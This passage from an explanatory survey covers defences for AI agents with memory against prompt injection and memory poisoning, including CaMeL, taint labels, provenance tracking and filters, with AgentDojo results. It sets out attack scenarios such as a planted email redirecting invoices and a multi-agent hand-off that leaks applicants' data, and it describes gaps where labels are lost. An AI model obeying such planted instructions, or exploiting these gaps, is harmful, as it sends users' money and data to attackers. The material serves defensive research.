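The system saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. Suppose the workshop's assistant receives an email claiming that the owner wants invoices sent to a new address. The sender is untrusted, so the email scores 0.2 for origin. If the model classifies the claim as an instruction (t = 1.0), vulnerability is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 and the system rejects it. If the model classifies it as a workflow (t = 0.7), vulnerability is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the system saves it, as long as its usefulness is above 0.4. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a false address for a known customer would pass easily. The researchers chose the weights by intuition, and the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

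At the strictest level, a model applies a seven-point checklist and rejects any memory that could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model looks for signs that the attacker's text misled the first. On GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, these checks reduced storage of the planted content to 15% on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, could not apply the checklist reliably and still admitted 77%.

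A separate screen examines memories again when the agent retrieves them, and drops those that contain instructions, contradict trusted entries or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both the strictest level and this screen, average attack success fell below 12% on the three more capable models and to 20% on Llama. The defence made the agent only slightly less useful. In a simulated working week with the A-Mem memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01–0.04 on three of the four models. However, the agent needs extra model calls for every memory it saves or retrieves, and the researchers tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Adaptive attacks would probably do better, as they did against Pulipaka and colleagues' refined instructions.

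### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a request to tell Bob about a meeting, where Bob's address has to come from messages in a shared channel.

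The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, fetching the messages and storing them in a variable that the planning model never reads.

The interpreter calls the other model to extract the address. That model reads the messages but has no tools, so hostile text can't make it send anything. The interpreter stores the model's answer with labels that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tool, the values passed to it and their labels against a policy, a rule written in code that allows or refuses the action.

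A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step that copies private files to a stranger, because the planning model finishes the program before anything reads the message. The message can still make the reading model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would then send a harmless-looking message to the wrong person. The labels show that the address came from a channel where outsiders can write, so a policy can refuse to use it as a recipient.

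This protection covers only what the system tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a gap in CaMeL when a program changes a value only under some condition. Suppose the program changes a variable from "no" to "yes" if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter never runs that step and never labels the variable, even though its value reveals that the email doesn't mention a merger.

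### What the restrictions cost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary task while a tool result contains a planted instruction. It has 97 user tasks, 35 attacker goals and 74 tools. It measures the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks that the agent completes with and without an attack.

In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks. The researchers adapted CaMeL's released code for their set-up, which may account for part of its low score. SecureClaw, which keeps an agent's usual loop of calling a tool and reading the result, completed 59 tasks and let through a small share of the attacks. *Kairos* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. In one of its set-ups, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against CaMeL and 5.4%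 against Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. CaMeL completed 40.4% of the attack-free tasks and Progent completed 82.1%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because CaMeL's planning model has to choose the steps without reading the data, which is difficult when the right next step depends on the contents of an email. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that more capable models seem to cope better.

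Several designs from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which tracks where data may flow without splitting the agent into a planner and a reader. Its usefulness was similar to CaMeL's, and it stopped every attack but one. Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's structure but check the whole plan against the rules before any tool runs. If a plan could break a rule, their software describes how, and the planning model can repair the plan. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step, and it allows rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a security team disconnects a computer. Because the software simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

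*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on individual tool calls. On one AgentDojo suite, it stopped every attack and lowered the task completion rate when there was no attack by 8.3 percentage points, from 79.2%. An older defence, which chooses a limited set of tools before each task, let 11.8% of attacks through and lowered the completion rate by 20.8 points because it sometimes removed tools that the task needed. A good rule about single actions can therefore be both safer and less restrictive than a rule about whole tools.

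### Following a label into memory

AgentDojo treats each task as a single session, so success on it doesn't show what happens when untrusted text enters memory. Das and colleagues extended the idea to memory with a simple policy for their email assistant. Each session starts untainted, becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and stays tainted until it ends. Any memory the assistant saves takes the session's label, and the software blocks all sending in a tainted session.

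In the workshop example, the assistant reads the email claiming that the owner wants invoices sent to a new address, which taints the session. The assistant then saves a note about the owner's supposed preference, and the note is tainted too. Three weeks later, the owner starts a new session and asks the assistant to send the March invoices. The search retrieves the note, which taints the new session. When the assistant tries to send the invoices to the new address, the software blocks the email because the session is tainted, regardless of how convincing the note is or whether the model treats it as true.

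The researchers prove that this holds for every such attack. A planted note could make the assistant send the email only if the later session were untainted at the time of sending. But the assistant wrote the note after reading the inbox, so the note is tainted, and retrieving it taints the session. In the tests, the attack never succeeded against this policy with any of the memory systems.

The policy labels whole sessions, so it would also block the invoices if the assistant used the correct address from the owner's own contacts. With Mem0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, average success across seven kinds of ordinary task fell from 94% to 65%. The assistant could no longer read an email and then reply to it, even when the user dictated the whole reply. The policy is close to unusable for an assistant that handles correspondence unless the user can approve exceptions.

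A finer rule, following CaMeL, would label individual values, so the software could check where the recipient's address came from. If it came from the owner's contacts, the invoices could go out, even though a tainted note was also in the context. If it came only from the stranger's email, the software could block the email or ask the owner to approve it, showing the new address and the original message's sender and date. An owner who had never heard of the change could refuse and delete the note.

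*PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory built on such labels. The planning model can read trusted entries, but for an untrusted one it receives only a reference with no text. When the user confirms an untrusted entry, the software leaves the original unchanged and creates a trusted copy with a limited scope, containing exactly the text the user saw. The user can therefore approve an address for invoices without approving it for every other purpose. Text the user pastes in also counts as untrusted, which is sensible because people often paste text they haven't written or read closely.

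### When a summary drops the label

Suppose the workshop's assistant condenses its notes every month and writes a new entry on how the business handles invoices. The entry includes the new address but not the email it came from. The software treats the entry as the assistant's own work, and the next time the owner sends invoices, they go to the attacker. Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant succeeded in much the same way.

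In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested an agent over two sessions. In the first, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. With no defence, the software treated the summary as trusted and allowed the email. Adding a digital signature to each memory made no difference, because a signature shows who wrote the summary, not what it was based on. When the software kept a link from the summary to the original document, the summary inherited the document's label and the software blocked the email.

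That comparison used scripted behaviour to isolate the mechanism. In a test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials, while the agent that kept the link never made it. The sample is small, but the result follows from how the defence works, as long as the software records the link.

Recording the right links is difficult when many entries contribute to one summary. If every entry in the context counts as a source, labels spread to memories that have little to do with the hostile text. MemLineage can instead have a model score how much each source influenced the new entry, and pass on the label only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou examined a case in which the first score is 0.9 and each further summary multiplies it by 0.7. After five summaries, the score is:

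0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.3 would keep the label through four summaries and lose it at the fifth. An entry with no strong source then counts as trusted by default, when a security system should treat it as untrusted. An attacker who could lower the scores could remove the label sooner. *AgentKernel* (2026) also tries to avoid labelling everything, by identifying which parts of a conversation support a memory and applying only the restrictions those parts require. This keeps more memories usable, but if the system misidentifies the supporting parts, a memory could lose a restriction it needs.

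Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL, gave one of them a database containing a planted instruction, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Although each agent followed the rules, the planted text changed from data to instruction when the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent then wrote a plan that included the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

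Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark that extends AgentDojo to several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that ordinary attacks seldom exploit this gap, but the demonstration shows that a targeted attack can.

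### False facts, rules and approvals

A restriction on actions can't protect a user from a false statement that triggers no action. In the only attack that counted as a success against TACIT, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, which is necessary if an assistant is to help people choose hotels. The researchers reasonably blame AgentDojo's scoring, which only looks for certain words in the answer, but a user who read the quotation could still have changed the booking.

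The same applies to memory, as with the supplier's false bank account. Provenance could still help if the assistant displayed it. A note beside the account number, such as "From an email received on 3 March", would give the owner a reason to phone the supplier, but only if the owner noticed the note and doubted the email.

Somebody also has to write the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. A bank can pay specialists to decide which sources may supply an account number, but the owner of a small workshop will rely on whatever rules the developer provides. A general default, such as never sending documents to an address found only in a stranger's email, would stop the invoice attack but would also interrupt the owner whenever a real customer moved office. Language models can translate a company's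 written policy or a user's request into formal rules, as NOMOS and CaMeLoT do in different ways. This saves work, but if the model mistranslates a rule, the software will still enforce it strictly.

Asking the user to approve doubtful actions makes strict rules easier to tolerate, but frequent requests are likely to weaken the check. Suppose an assistant asks for approval ten times a day and one request in 5,000 comes from an attack. On average, the user would approve harmless requests for more than a year before a hostile one appeared, and might no longer read them closely by then. Agents can also repeat a refused action. In a small AgentDojo test by Ouyang and Hou, removing the hostile text and having the model try again led to an average of 5.2 refused calls per case. If each refusal had prompted an approval request, the user would have faced the same decision several times in one task.

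Replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as the account number on an authenticated bill, worked better in that test. This reduced refusals to 0.3 per case, and the agent completed five of the six tasks with no successful attack. However, the researchers supplied the correct bill details as trusted data, and a real assistant may have no trusted record to correct the false one.

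### Where training and filters do better

Training a model to resist planted instructions protects every product that uses the model, including those whose developers have written no policies. Some recent models resist well on AgentDojo without a separate defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive attacks for the benchmark, which succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, in 52.4% of cases, but against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8%. Claude completed 70.2% of the ordinary tasks. Adding one of the system-level defences reduced this by about a third, to 45.6%, while the success rate of adaptive attacks fell only from 1.8% to 1.5%.

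Low attack success rates on AgentDojo may not carry over to attacks on memory, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the older methods but not MEMGHOST. AutoDojo's result supports training models as a defence, but it is weak evidence that a trained model can safely control a bank account without further checks.

Some simple defences lower attack success without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares AgentDojo's built-in defences on GPT-4o, using runs from 2024. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered attack success from 45.7% to 25.4% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67.1% to 82.9%, presumably because the repetition helped the model follow the request. A filter that used a classifier to detect prompt injection lowered attack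 success to 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks, about as few as CaMeL did in the Kairos tests.

Filters also cover harms that restrictions on actions miss. A filter can keep a false bank account or a planted product recommendation out of memory, whereas a rule about sending email has no effect on either. Even an imperfect filter protects better against bad advice than a perfect rule about actions, because bad advice may not cause any forbidden action. Filters can also be added to an existing assistant without rebuilding the software that runs it, and they don't require a list of every dangerous action.

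For payments and outgoing files, a rule outside the model is more worth the trouble than a filter, because an attacker can revise an email until it gets past one. The two kinds of defence can work together. AM-Sentry records each memory's source and type when saving it, and uses those records to screen memories at retrieval. A developer could use the same records to decide whether a remembered address may receive an invoice, so a note that got past the filter still could not authorise sending anything.
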